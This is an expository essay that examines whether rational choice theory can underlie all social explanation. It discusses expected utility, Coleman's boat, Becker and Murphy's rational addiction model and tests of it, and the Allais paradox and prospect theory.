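# Rational choice theory as a single foundation for social explanation

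## What the claim says

According to rational choice theory, people choose, from the options open to them, the one they most prefer given their beliefs. The theory is most established in economics, where it is used to explain what people buy, sell and produce. Some economists, and since the 1950s many political scientists and sociologists, hold the universal claim, which is that this one theory can underlie the explanation of all social phenomena, including revolutions and marriages as well as prices. Critics answer that social outcomes come from mixed motives, institutions and accidents, and that no general laws govern what these produce together.

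### One commuter, then a thousand

A trip to work illustrates the theory's few basic terms. Anna can go by car, bicycle or bus. Her preferences are her ranking of these options, and on a dry day she puts the car first, the bicycle second and the bus last. Theorists call such a ranking rational if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, Anna either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out being unable to compare them. It is transitive if, when she prefers the car to the bicycle and the bicycle to the bus, she also prefers the car to the bus. If her ranking contained a cycle, she might have no best option, because there would be another she preferred to whichever one she picked.

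A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Car, bicycle and bus could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 900, 14 and −6, because at this stage only the order matters. Saying that Anna maximises utility means only that she chooses the highest-ranked option available to her. It doesn't imply that she calculates anything or seeks pleasure.

What Anna can get depends on her constraints, which include income, time, prices, law and what other people do. Parking in the centre costs £15 a day and she has £5 to spend on travel, so she cycles. If her employer starts paying for parking, she drives. Her behaviour changes but her ranking of the options doesn't. Rational choice theorists like to explain behaviour this way. *Sociological Rational Choice Theory* (Hechter and Kanazawa 1997), a survey by two sociologists who favour the approach, gives a practical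 reason: constraints can be observed, whereas values are inside people's heads and far harder to measure.

Now suppose the employer pays for nothing and it may rain. Anna has to weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely she thinks it is. The standard rule tells her to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of the action, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities Anna gives them, which add up to 1, and u(x) is the utility of an outcome. Suppose a dry ride is worth 10 to her, a wet ride 0, and the bus 6 in any weather. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she cycles. At 50 per cent it falls to 5 and she takes the bus. At 40 per cent she is indifferent, because giving the bus a 6 means that she finds it exactly as good as a 60 per cent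 chance of a dry ride and a 40 per cent chance of a wet one. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities now matter as well as their order, though the zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary.

The last term, equilibrium, means a state in which nobody gains by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. Suppose 1,000 commuters all ride a bus that has its own lane and always takes 45 minutes. The city then makes parking free. Driving takes 15 minutes on an empty road, plus one minute for every 20 cars, and the commuters care only about travel time. People switch to driving as long as it is quicker. At 600 drivers, the car takes 15 + 600/20 = 45 minutes, the same as the bus, and people stop switching because nobody can get to work sooner by changing alone. Free parking has put 600 cars on the road without shortening anyone's commute.

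Hechter and Kanazawa see explaining results like this one as the theory's purpose. They leave the question of what a rational person will do to decision theory and use the name "rational choice theory" only for the study of social outcomes. These outcomes can be stable, unintended and bad for the people who produce them, even when they all act rationally.

### Thin and thick versions

The thin version of the theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so Anna's ranking could have rested on anything, including speed, exercise or a wish to annoy her brother. A thick version specifies people's goals, usually their own material gain. The example of the thousand commuters likewise fixed what they wanted.

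Hechter and Kanazawa acknowledge weaknesses in both kinds of model. Thin models have so little content that a theorist can reconcile them with nearly any behaviour after the event. If Anna takes the bus on a fine morning, for example, the theorist can say she wanted to read. Thick models, in the survey's words, "often are just plain wrong". Their defence relies on large numbers. If private passions, such as Mozart or horse racing, occur at random across a population, they tend to cancel out, so the common interest in wealth, which buys most things, determines the overall pattern of behaviour. But unusual values do not cancel out where they cluster, as they may in a sect or an aggrieved region, and predictions based on wealth alone are then wrong.

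A thick theory need not assume that people are selfish; it can give them completely altruistic preferences, or a concern for status or fairness. Parenthood is an example. Children once brought their parents an economic return. In rich countries they now cost more than they bring in, yet people still have them, so a material motive does not explain parenthood there. Hechter and Kanazawa, with a colleague, proposed instead that children reduce uncertainty in their parents' lives. They predicted that people who face more uncertainty, or have fewer other ways to reduce it, are more likely to become parents, and they report that a first test largely supported the idea. The prediction could have failed, which is a strength. But the example also shows how a thick theory can slide back towards a thin one. If theorists may replace each failed motive with any other, the theory as a whole becomes compatible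 with anything.

### Individuals who do not maximise

Many arguments for rational choice theory are really arguments for methodological individualism, the view that social facts should be explained through the actions of individuals, rational or not. The German sociologist Max Weber gave this view its classic statement in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber reasoned that social science aims to understand why people do what they do, and that only beliefs and intentions make an action understandable in that way. Only individuals have beliefs and intentions, he argued, even though people often speak as if states and companies have them too.

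This reasoning does not require people to be maximisers. Some theories trace revolutions to frustration. Improving conditions raise people's hopes, and when those hopes are disappointed, people become aggressive and revolt. These theories explain revolutions entirely through individuals, but the individuals lash out without pursuing any goal. Individualism and rational choice theory became hard to tell apart in the 1980s, largely because the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster moved from individualism to the view that action is the choice of efficient means, as though the first implied the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step a non sequitur. An individualist could just as well adopt Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which centres on people reaching an understanding with one another.

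The maximisers in a rational choice model also need not be individual people. James Coleman's *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), an ambitious attempt to rebuild sociology on rational choice, uses the board game Diplomacy, in which each player controls a European power, to illustrate a system whose actors are nations. So a good case for explaining society through individuals does not, by itself, favour rational choice theory.

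### Down, across and up

Coleman, an American sociologist, also drew the best-known diagram of how individual action enters a social explanation. First, social conditions shape what individuals want, what they believe and what they can do. Individuals then act, and finally their actions combine into a social outcome, a step usually called aggregation. Sociologists call the diagram Coleman's boat because its path runs from society down to the individual and back up. In the city with free parking, a policy changes the price each commuter faces, the commuters choose, and 600 separate choices to drive together slow the traffic.

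Coleman applied the scheme to Weber's thesis that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. At the level of whole societies, the thesis is a correlation across a handful of countries that differed in many ways besides religion. Coleman breaks it into three propositions. Protestant doctrine gives its adherents certain values. People with those values take a new attitude to economic life, treating work as a calling and dropping traditional ways. When enough people share that attitude, it helps bring about a capitalist economy.

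An explanation can fail at any of the three links. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, poses a question about each link that helps locate the fault.

*How does the social change affect the people?* It may never have reached them, or it may have affected different people differently. Also, part of a community's becoming Protestant is that its members adopt Protestant values, so the first arrow, from the conversion to those values, does not quite link a cause to its effect.

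The theory of action may be wrong about how people's behaviour changes. As Coleman concedes, people misjudge odds, give in to temptation or act in a rage, and a maximising model will then predict the wrong act even from a perfectly accurate description of their situation.

*How do the changed actions bring about the outcome?* Coleman complains that Weber's book is "almost totally silent" on this point. Diligent Calvinists do not by themselves make up a factory, so an answer would have to explain whether the new attitude mattered in workers, employers, or both, how the positions in a capitalist enterprise came into being, and what gave people a reason to fill them.

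Coleman thought social scientists neglected this last link more than the others, and Ylikoski's examples support this. In the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, households that have no wish for segregation can still sort themselves into sharply segregated neighbourhoods, so nobody could infer the residents' preferences from the final map. Each household that moves changes both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins, which unsettles neighbours who had been content. Ylikoski therefore adds a loop to the diagram, running from people's actions back to other people's situations. The *US News* rankings of American law schools are an example. Applicants used them because they made a bewildering choice easy. Deans who thought the rankings were badly done then had to care about them. Employers began to consult them too, which made a high-ranked degree worth more and put the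 deans under still greater pressure.

None of this assumes that people maximise utility. Ylikoski argues that any theory of action can fill the middle step, including one from cognitive science that dispenses with reasons and goals, and *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* (2026) likewise keeps the diagram separate from theory and explanation as such. Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, rejects even the demand that every explanation pass through individuals. Coleman chose rational choice for the middle step mainly because it is simple. A theory with three parts soon becomes unmanageable, and he preferred to keep the complexity in the steps down to individuals and back up to the social level. For most of his book he needs only the everyday idea that people act for reasons. He introduces utility maximisation explicitly in the final part, with the mathematics.

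### Three strengths of the universal claim

People who say that rational choice theory underlies all of social science may mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another.

The claim may mean that every action maximises something. Coleman comes close to this when he writes that much of what observers call irrational only looks that way because they have not found the actor's point of view. But he accepts that people sometimes act self-destructively, and that some acts are easiest to describe without any purpose at all. He judges a theory built on rationality by how far it keeps reducing the part of social life it cannot explain. That is a research programme, which can succeed or fail. By contrast, the claim that every action maximises something is very hard to refute if the theorist may choose the "something" after seeing the action. If the "something"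 is money, anyone who gives anonymously to a stranger refutes the claim.

A stronger version of the claim is that every social outcome can be explained from such actions. This does not follow from the claim about single actions. A planner who knows that all 1,000 commuters want the quickest journey cannot predict the traffic until she also knows the road's capacity and the bus's speed. The theory of choice does not supply those facts, which belong to the steps down and up.

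Opinions divide on whether the stronger version could survive if many single actions did not maximise anything. Hechter and Kanazawa report that rational choice theorists deny that a mistaken picture of individuals invalidates a theory of social outcomes. The essay *How does rational choice theory relate to social facts and individual psychology?* takes the opposite side, using the example of public radio, to which few listeners donate. A theorist can model the listeners' situation as a game in which each does best by leaving the giving to others, so low donations are the equilibrium. But this explains the station's shortage of money only if the listeners are, at least roughly, self-interested maximisers. If they are not, the model's result is correct only by luck. That argument seems right if the aim is to explain and not only to forecast. It also allows the theory to be true of some actions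 and not others. The essay suggests that people may maximise when they buy a loaf of bread but follow emotion and commitment when they choose a political party.

The strongest version of the claim is that the theory can produce law-like results about society, meaning statements that hold generally and support predictions about new cases. Explaining outcomes one at a time does not produce such results. Coleman discusses the South Sea bubble of 1720, when a craze for shares in a trading company spread through part of the English public and then collapsed. A good account could show how each wave of buying fed the next and how a loss of trust ended the craze, yet still yield no law of bubbles. Some sociologists look instead for laws about individual behaviour. Esser (2026), in *Theories of Middle Range*, reports the objection that sociological explanations must always rest on general laws, and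 that these are laws about how actors act. Even if such laws exist and hold everywhere, social results could vary from town to town, because the same law of choice gives a different number of drivers on a wider road.

The political scientist Ferejohn and the philosopher Satz defend both universalism and unification, which means explaining many different phenomena with the same few principles. But they allow that universalism in social science may be partial, so that one causal mechanism governs action regardless of context, though only within certain classes of choice.

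### Princeton and Chicago

Rational choice theory has two traditions, and Foka-Kavalieraki (2025), in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, argues that scholars have confused them for decades. The axiomatic tradition began at Princeton in the 1940s, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational decision and a mathematics of strategic games. It developed at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, largely with military money, and its users were planners who wanted better decisions in war and administration. In the Chicago tradition, Milton Friedman and his student Gary Becker judged a theory by its predictions about real behaviour, especially how people respond to prices and incentives. Becker assumed that people choose the best of the options they believe they have, and that what they value may be selfish, loyal or spiteful. Foka-Kavalieraki describes the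 axiomatic tradition as decision-making for control and the Chicago tradition as decision-making as choice. To illustrate the contrast, she recounts that RAND suppressed a 1963 report the economist Ronald Coase had written for it, which proposed that the government auction radio frequencies. She probably separates the traditions too cleanly. Friedman often attended the seminars of the Cowles Commission, an axiomatic group based at Chicago until 1955, and she places James Buchanan in the Chicago tradition although the historian S. M. Amadae treats him as a leading figure in the RAND tradition.

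Political scientists drew on both. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed voters and officials with the assumptions that economists apply to buyers and sellers, and William Riker modelled how coalitions form. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group often have no reason to work for an interest they share, since each does better by leaving the work to the others. Hechter and Kanazawa quote an estimate that the share of articles in the *American Political Science Review* using rational choice premises rose from zero in 1957 to nearly 40 per cent in 1992. Sociologists were slower to adopt the approach. In 1997, seven years after Coleman's book, no American sociology department specialised in it, though it was better established in the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. By then its users had applied it to subjects that economists had once not studied, such as religion,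 where they treated churches as firms competing for members. They followed the example of Becker, who had combined maximising with stable preferences and market equilibrium and applied the combination to crime, marriage and the number of children people have.

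## Addiction explained without a change of tastes

In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) wants economists to combine the assumptions of maximising, market equilibrium and stable preferences, and to use them "relentlessly and unflinchingly". He counts even the search for a husband or wife as a market. By preferences he means underlying wants, such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy, rather than tastes for particular goods such as oranges. He assumes that these preferences hardly change over time and differ little between rich and poor or between societies, a claim that experiments in different societies later tested.

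In this approach everything has a price, even where no money changes hands, and economists call these implicit prices shadow prices. An hour in the waiting room is part of the price of seeing a doctor, so longer waits should discourage patients just as higher fees do. Becker came to believe that the approach applies to "all human behavior", including emotional decisions and rare ones. He conceded that it had shed little light on war. He attributed this to a lack of effort rather than to the approach being irrelevant, but nobody can check that explanation until someone makes the effort.

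In the same essay, Becker argues that a heavy smoker may know exactly what cigarettes do to her and keep smoking because the years she would gain by quitting matter less to her than the hardship of doing so. Addiction still looks like the hardest case for the assumption that preferences are stable. A woman who smoked one cigarette a day at sixteen and smokes thirty at forty seems to want them more than she used to, and may say she wishes she didn't.

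### Reasons for holding tastes fixed

Becker took up the problem with his Chicago colleague George Stigler. Their paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker 1977) reinterpreted the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes. People don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, they wrote, because the mountains will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They proposed to treat tastes the same way. Differences in behaviour must then come from prices and incomes, broadly defined to include shadow prices and the value of people's time.

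Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove directly that tastes stay fixed, and they listed facts the assumption did not yet explain, such as inflation and the small number of Jewish farmers. They argued that it makes for better research. An economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops there and leaves the rest to psychologists, while one who assumes fixed tastes must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. The assumption also stops the theorist from rescuing a failed prediction with a new motive.

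The history of family size shows the policy at its best. Birth rates fell as countries grew rich, and one could say that people came to want fewer children. Becker's first explanation, in 1960, treated children as durable goods and attributed the smaller families of the better-off to their greater knowledge of contraception. *Gary Becker* (Heckman 2015), an admiring account by another Chicago economist, describes how critics and colleagues helped Becker find a better explanation. Raising children takes time, mostly the mother's, and that time costs more as women's wages rise. When parents spend more on each child, every additional child also becomes more expensive. Birth rates can therefore fall as incomes rise even if people want children as much as before, and the same reasoning implies that educating women will lower fertility.

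Stigler and Becker also argued that "no other approach of remotely comparable generality and power is available". Becker (1992) made the same claim fifteen years later in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, and said he was only asserting it. This is a fair reason to try the theory first on a new problem but a poor reason to believe the result, since a theory that covers everything may be wrong about heroin even when a theory that covers only drugs is right.

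### Music gets cheaper and euphoria gets dearer

To explain addiction with fixed tastes, Stigler and Becker separated what people buy from what they enjoy. In their model, households want records or heroin only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce what they enjoy, such as the appreciation of music or a feeling of euphoria. Their taste for these things stays the same, but experience changes the amount of goods and time needed to produce them.

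Suppose a woman earns £12 an hour, and listening to music costs her nothing but time. As a novice she needs two hours to get one unit of appreciation, so its shadow price is £24. Years of listening train her ear until one hour is enough, and the price falls to £12. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper. Listening today also saves her time in later years, which lowers the real price further:

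shadow price = w/MP − A

Here w is her hourly wage, MP is the appreciation that one more hour gives her, and A is the value of the time that today's practice will save later.

Whether she also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly she responds to the lower price. If she goes from 5 units a month to 12, her listening time rises from 10 hours to 12, but if she goes only to 8 units, it falls to 8 hours. Economists call demand elastic when the quantity changes by a larger proportion than the price, and inelastic when it changes by a smaller one. Music therefore takes up more and more of her time only if her demand for appreciation is elastic.

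Heroin works in reverse, because each use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria. A therefore becomes a cost, and the formula adds it. Suppose a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two later. A user who responds by cutting back from 10 units of euphoria a month to 6 now takes 12 doses instead of 10. He is using more heroin and enjoying it less, which does sound like addiction, but his taste for euphoria has not changed. In the model, his use grew because his demand for euphoria was inelastic, whereas most people would say that addiction makes demand inelastic. The model also implies that someone who foresaw all this and took heroin anyway would be worse off if the authorities stopped him.

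Stigler and Becker explained custom, advertising and fashion in the same way. Old people keep to their habits because they have few years left to benefit from learning new skills. An advertisement lowers the shadow price of prestige by persuading buyers that a bracelet brings more of it than they had thought. These accounts are ingenious, but a critic could fairly suspect that they just relabel changes in taste as changes in shadow prices. Stigler and Becker replied that explanations based on prices are more constrained, because people must buy less of what becomes more expensive, for example, whereas tastes can change in any direction.

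### A stock of past use

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built the model that became the standard one in economics. A rational addict, in their sense, follows a consistent plan for maximising utility over a lifetime. Her utility at any moment depends on ordinary goods, on how much she smokes now, and on a stock S that past smoking has left behind. If c is her current smoking and δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period, then

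change in S = c − δS

A larger stock makes her life worse, through ill health or lost earnings, and it can make the next cigarette more attractive.

She knows all this and plans accordingly, discounting future utility at a rate σ. The higher σ is, the less she cares about later years. The full price of a cigarette is its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later.

The stock therefore affects her smoking in two ways. It strengthens her craving, but it also raises the full price of another cigarette, because the harm grows faster as the stock builds up. In the simplest version of the model, past smoking raises present smoking if

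(σ + 2δ) × *a* > *b*

where *a* is how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of one more cigarette, and *b* is how quickly the harm worsens as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy define potential addiction by this condition, so the same good can be addictive for one person and not for another. A person who discounts the future heavily is more at risk. So is one for whom the effects of past use fade quickly, since the later harm then counts for less.

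Strong addiction produces a threshold stock, above which smoking grows and below which it declines. Suppose a fifth of the stock fades each year. A smoker with a stock of 100 must smoke 20 packs a year to keep it level. If she wants 25, the stock grows and her smoking grows with it. With a stock of 80, she would need 16 packs. If she wants only 10, the stock shrinks and she drifts towards giving up. Small differences at the start can thus lead to heavy smoking or to none, which fits the fact that few people smoke just a little.

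Becker and Murphy use the threshold to explain several familiar features of addiction. A soldier under stress in Vietnam may take enough heroin to pass the threshold and stay addicted after he comes home, although most addicted veterans did stop. The strongest addictions can end only abruptly, because near the threshold a slight change in circumstances switches the best plan from heavy use to abstinence. The model also allows for unhappy addicts. People may start drinking because of a divorce or a death, and according to the model they would be even unhappier without alcohol.

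Most of these features were known before anyone wrote down the model, so explaining them is a weak test. But the model also predicts that addicts will respond to expected price changes, unlike theories in which they simply follow their habits. Suppose a smoker learns that cigarettes will cost more next year. She expects to smoke less then, so a stock built up now will add less to her enjoyment later but will still harm her. She therefore cuts down today, before the price rises. A smoker who never looked ahead would not cut down until the price rose.

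### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy pointed to the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health as early evidence of foresight. They cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years later. People who gave no thought to the future would have had little reason to heed a warning about it. But the warning may also have made smoking less respectable, and this evidence does not test the prediction about prices.

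Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested that prediction with cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that people smoked less when the following year's price was higher. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, as the model implies. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a lasting price rise of 10 per cent would eventually cut smoking by about 6 per cent, a long-run elasticity of about 0.6. Similar studies of cigarettes and other substances mostly agreed.

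Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the method behind these results to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. Their tests on simulated data showed that the method tends to give false positives when a good's consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when demand causes even a small part of the movement in prices. National and state data often have both features. The fault may lie in the usual equation more than in the theory, since a simpler equation derived from the same model classes milk as a habit without foresight and cigarettes as a rational addiction. Still, a positive result from the older method is weak evidence of rational addiction, because the method gives the same result for milk.

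Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, had already found other faults in the cigarette study. Between 1973 and 1996, states changed their cigarette taxes 160 times but enacted only 8 of those changes a year or more before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have known next year's price. The data also recorded sales by wholesalers, not what people smoked. The most serious fault was that a gradual rise in taxes in states where smoking was already declining would produce the same pattern as smokers cutting back in anticipation of higher prices. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the result changed sign, and a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year.

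They therefore designed a better test. Legislatures often pass a tax rise weeks or months before it takes effect, so smokers can know about it before they pay it. Gruber and Köszegi measured smoking month by month using American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which state whether the mother smoked and how much. An announced tax rise big enough to add 10 per cent to the price reduced these women's smoking by about 1.8 per cent before it took effect. When they allowed each state its own trend, the figure was about 1.5 per cent, so this time the result held up.

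Sales figures for the whole population moved in the opposite direction. In California, which announced a tax rise of 25 cents a pack in November 1988, sales went from 6.7 packs per head that month to 8.7 in December, then dropped to about 6 once the tax took effect. People were stocking up, which also takes foresight and makes sales a bad guide to smoking. Pregnant women and new mothers are not typical smokers, and they may have had other reasons to cut down, but those reasons would have had to coincide with the tax announcements. This is the theory's best evidence, and it counts strongly against the view that addicts never look ahead.

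### Plans that smokers do not keep

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker carries out her plans because her preferences between this year and next stay consistent as time passes. Gruber and Köszegi kept most of the model but dropped this assumption. Their smokers give extra weight to the present, so they can look ahead and still fail to do what they planned.

Suppose a smoker counts anything in the future at half its value. A cigarette tomorrow will give her pleasure worth 6 and do later harm worth 10. Today both are in the future, so she weighs 3 against 5 and decides not to smoke. The next day, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so she weighs 6 against 5 and smokes. Each time she chooses what she prefers at that moment, but no single ranking of plans fits both choices.

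Some of what smokers do fits this account better. Some bet with friends that they will quit. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A person with consistent preferences would have no use for such penalties, since making an option worse is pointless if she was not going to take it. Smokers also misjudge whether they will quit. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the ones who had expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later as the ones who had expected to continue.

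Becker and Murphy argued that failed attempts to quit can be rational. A person may not know which method will work for her, so she tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fails several times before finding one that works. Gruber and Köszegi accept that this is possible but doubt that smokers learn so slowly, since the average American smoker tried to quit about every eight and a half months, and over half of serious attempts failed within a week. Their evidence that smokers give special weight to the present is mostly indirect, as they admit, and other data conflict with it. In Russian household surveys from 1994 to 2020, neither adult smokers nor those aged 21 or under showed this weighting.

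The two models make such similar predictions about prices that Gruber and Köszegi could not tell them apart with their data, but they have very different implications for policy. If Becker and Murphy are right, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to other people. If smokers also act against their own plans, the government has a reason to tax the harm they do to themselves as well. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at about $30 a pack, roughly a hundred times the estimated harm to others, and calculated that even a modest tendency to act against one's own plans would justify at least another dollar of tax per pack. The best test of rational addiction therefore confirms that smokers look ahead, but it does not establish whether they are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense.

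### Costs that nobody can see

Becker knew that his approach could become empty. When people pass up what looks like a good opportunity, he assumed that taking it has a cost, perhaps a psychological one, that outsiders cannot easily see. He refused to call them irrational or to say that their values had changed. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* he admitted that this assumption completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, and he compared it with the assumption in physics that unobserved uses of energy preserve the law of conservation of energy. But physicists can often find the missing energy, for example by measuring heat. It is harder to find independent evidence of Becker's hidden costs, or of the sense of duty that some theorists use to explain voting.

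A smoker who says she wants to quit but does not shows the difficulty clearly. Becker and Murphy compare her to a single person who says he wants to marry. They argue that she will quit once she finds a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently greater than the short-term cost. Watching her could not refute this, because the theorist can assume a cost high enough to explain why she still smokes.

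Becker answers that assuming stable preferences restores the theory's empirical content. If a person's wants stay fixed, a visible change, such as a new tax, should alter her behaviour in a direction the theorist can predict. He held others to this standard, complaining that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had got stuck in tautologies by letting preferences vary.

The response to announced taxes supports him to some extent, since smokers might not have responded. They responded before the price rose, which matters because a fall in smoking afterwards would have proved little. As Heckman notes, Becker himself had shown in 1962 that even irrational buyers with limited budgets buy less of a good when its price rises. But the early response is also consistent with smokers being unable to keep to their plans, so it does not favour stable preferences over that explanation.

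The assumption of stable tastes also determines less than Becker's answer requires. In 1977 Stigler and Becker concluded from it that taxing harmful drugs and imprisoning dealers would have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use. In 1988 Becker and Murphy concluded that demand for addictive goods is, in the long run, more responsive to price than demand for other goods, and that severe penalties would greatly reduce heroin use. Both models hold tastes fixed. Their predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how past use affects later use, and nobody observes the stock of past use directly.

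Meanwhile the assumption that tastes are stable and shared grew weaker. Stigler and Becker had dismissed differences in taste as a "convenient crutch", and held that consistent use of their approach left no room for preferring the present to the future. For Becker and Murphy, that preference is a main reason why some people become addicts and others do not. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved more short-sightedly than others. By the time of his Nobel lecture, Becker was explaining how childhood shapes adult preferences, with the example of an Indian doctor in America who loves curry because he grew up on it. A defender can coherently say that each person's way of valuing things stays fixed and that past experience is one of its inputs, but this gives up the 1977 claim that differences in behaviour must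 come from prices and incomes.

Becker and Murphy also loosened the model by letting stressful events add directly to the stock, since otherwise all teenagers who had never smoked would start from the same point. This change yields new, testable predictions if researchers record events such as divorces and job losses separately, but if they infer the stress from the drinking itself, it only adds another unobserved factor.

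The Norwegian economist Ole Røgeberg has called theories of this kind empirically unfalsifiable. This charge is too strong for the prediction about announced taxes, but it fits the treatment of the smoker who wants to quit fairly well. In *Addiction Classics*, an assessment of the theory, Røgeberg observes that later economists extended it to match more and more patterns of consumption. He accepts it as a contribution to rational choice theory but rejects it as an explanation of real addiction. The statistician Andrew Gelman defends models with large gaps, including one he uses himself to study voting, yet Gelman (2009), in *Ole Rogeberg writes*, thought Røgeberg had a good case against this theory.

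Many of the people who built the theory seem to share some of these doubts. Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had published on the subject. Most called the literature a success that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning, but most also thought the empirical evidence was weak. Only 27 per cent believed it showed that addictions are a series of rational choices that make the addict as well off as possible. The respondents could not agree on what evidence would validate the theory.

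## Choosing between gambles

A smoker's motives and the drawbacks of her options are partly hidden, so a theorist can explain almost anything she does. This is harder with choices between gambles in a laboratory, because the experimenter states every prize and probability, and the participant only has to pick the gamble she prefers. If rational choice theory contains a true general law of individual choice, it should be easiest to find in these experiments.

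### Allais's two pairs

The obvious candidate is expected utility, the rule by which Anna weighed a wet ride against a dry one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if she followed this rule. Completeness and transitivity are two of them. The one that has caused most of the trouble is the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers gamble A to gamble B. Then, for any third gamble C and any probability p above zero, she must also prefer

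(A with probability p, otherwise C) to (B with probability p, otherwise C)

The reasoning behind it is attractive. Suppose Anna would rather have a tent than a camera. A friend will toss a coin. If it lands tails, Anna gets an umbrella. If it lands heads, she gets the tent or the camera, but she must choose which before the toss. The umbrella gives her no reason to switch to the camera, because her choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails.

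In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles. Many people break the axiom when they choose a gamble from each pair. In a common modern version, each gamble is a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
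| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people take the certain million when choosing between A and B, and many of them also choose D over C, since a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and D's prize is five times as large.

No utility function fits both answers. Let nothing be worth 0 and £1 million be worth 1, and call the utility of £5 million *v*. Gamble A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.10*v* + 0.89, so choosing A requires *v* below 1.1. C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.10*v*, so choosing D requires *v* above 1.1. The table shows why the answers conflict. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Under the independence axiom, people should ignore that column, and without that column the two choices are identical.

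These answers are less of a problem for the thin version of the theory, because someone who ranks the gambles A, B, D, C has a complete and transitive ranking and will choose exactly as most people do. A defender can therefore give up independence and keep consistent preferences, but she then loses the standard rule for combining what people want with what they believe.

The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had built his own theory on a version of the axiom, at first gave the popular answers. After working through a table like this one, he changed his second answer and called the original a mistake. His reaction is a good argument for expected utility as advice, but it is also evidence that even an expert did not follow the rule until he had worked it out on paper.

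### A 5 per cent chance that counts as 20

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which changes expected utility in two main ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, rather than as levels of total wealth. Each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the probabilities for small chances and lower for large ones.

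For a gamble that pays *z* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, a common version of the theory is

value = w(*p*) × *z*^α, where w(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

The parameter α sets how quickly the value of extra money diminishes, γ sets how strongly people distort probabilities, and δ raises or lowers the weights overall. If γ and δ are both 1, the weights equal the probabilities and the formula reduces to expected utility.

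Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, gives estimates from a 2006 experiment in Zurich. For nearly four fifths of the participants, the best values were α = 0.90, γ = 0.43 and δ = 0.86. With these values, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.20 and a 95 per cent chance about 0.75. A 95 per cent chance of 20 Swiss francs, which pays 19 francs on average, should then be worth the same as 14.6 francs for certain. Participants in a separate 2003 experiment in Zurich valued it at 15.16 francs on average.

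Decision weights can also explain Allais's pattern. With the same γ and δ, the 1 per cent chance of nothing in gamble B gets a weight of 0.14, while raising the chance of winning from 10 to 11 per cent adds less than 0.01. The two popular answers are then consistent for anyone who values £5 million at between about 1.03 and 1.55 times £1 million. But the α from Zurich implies a ratio of 4.3, and someone with that ratio would choose B. The formula can therefore fit Allais's answers only if the value of extra money falls much faster for sums in the millions than for the sums in francs.

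The reference point causes a deeper problem. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same final choice, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most of the first group took the certain amount, and most of the second took the gamble. No single ranking of final outcomes fits that pattern, so it is a problem for the thin version too, unless the theorist counts an option's description as part of the option.

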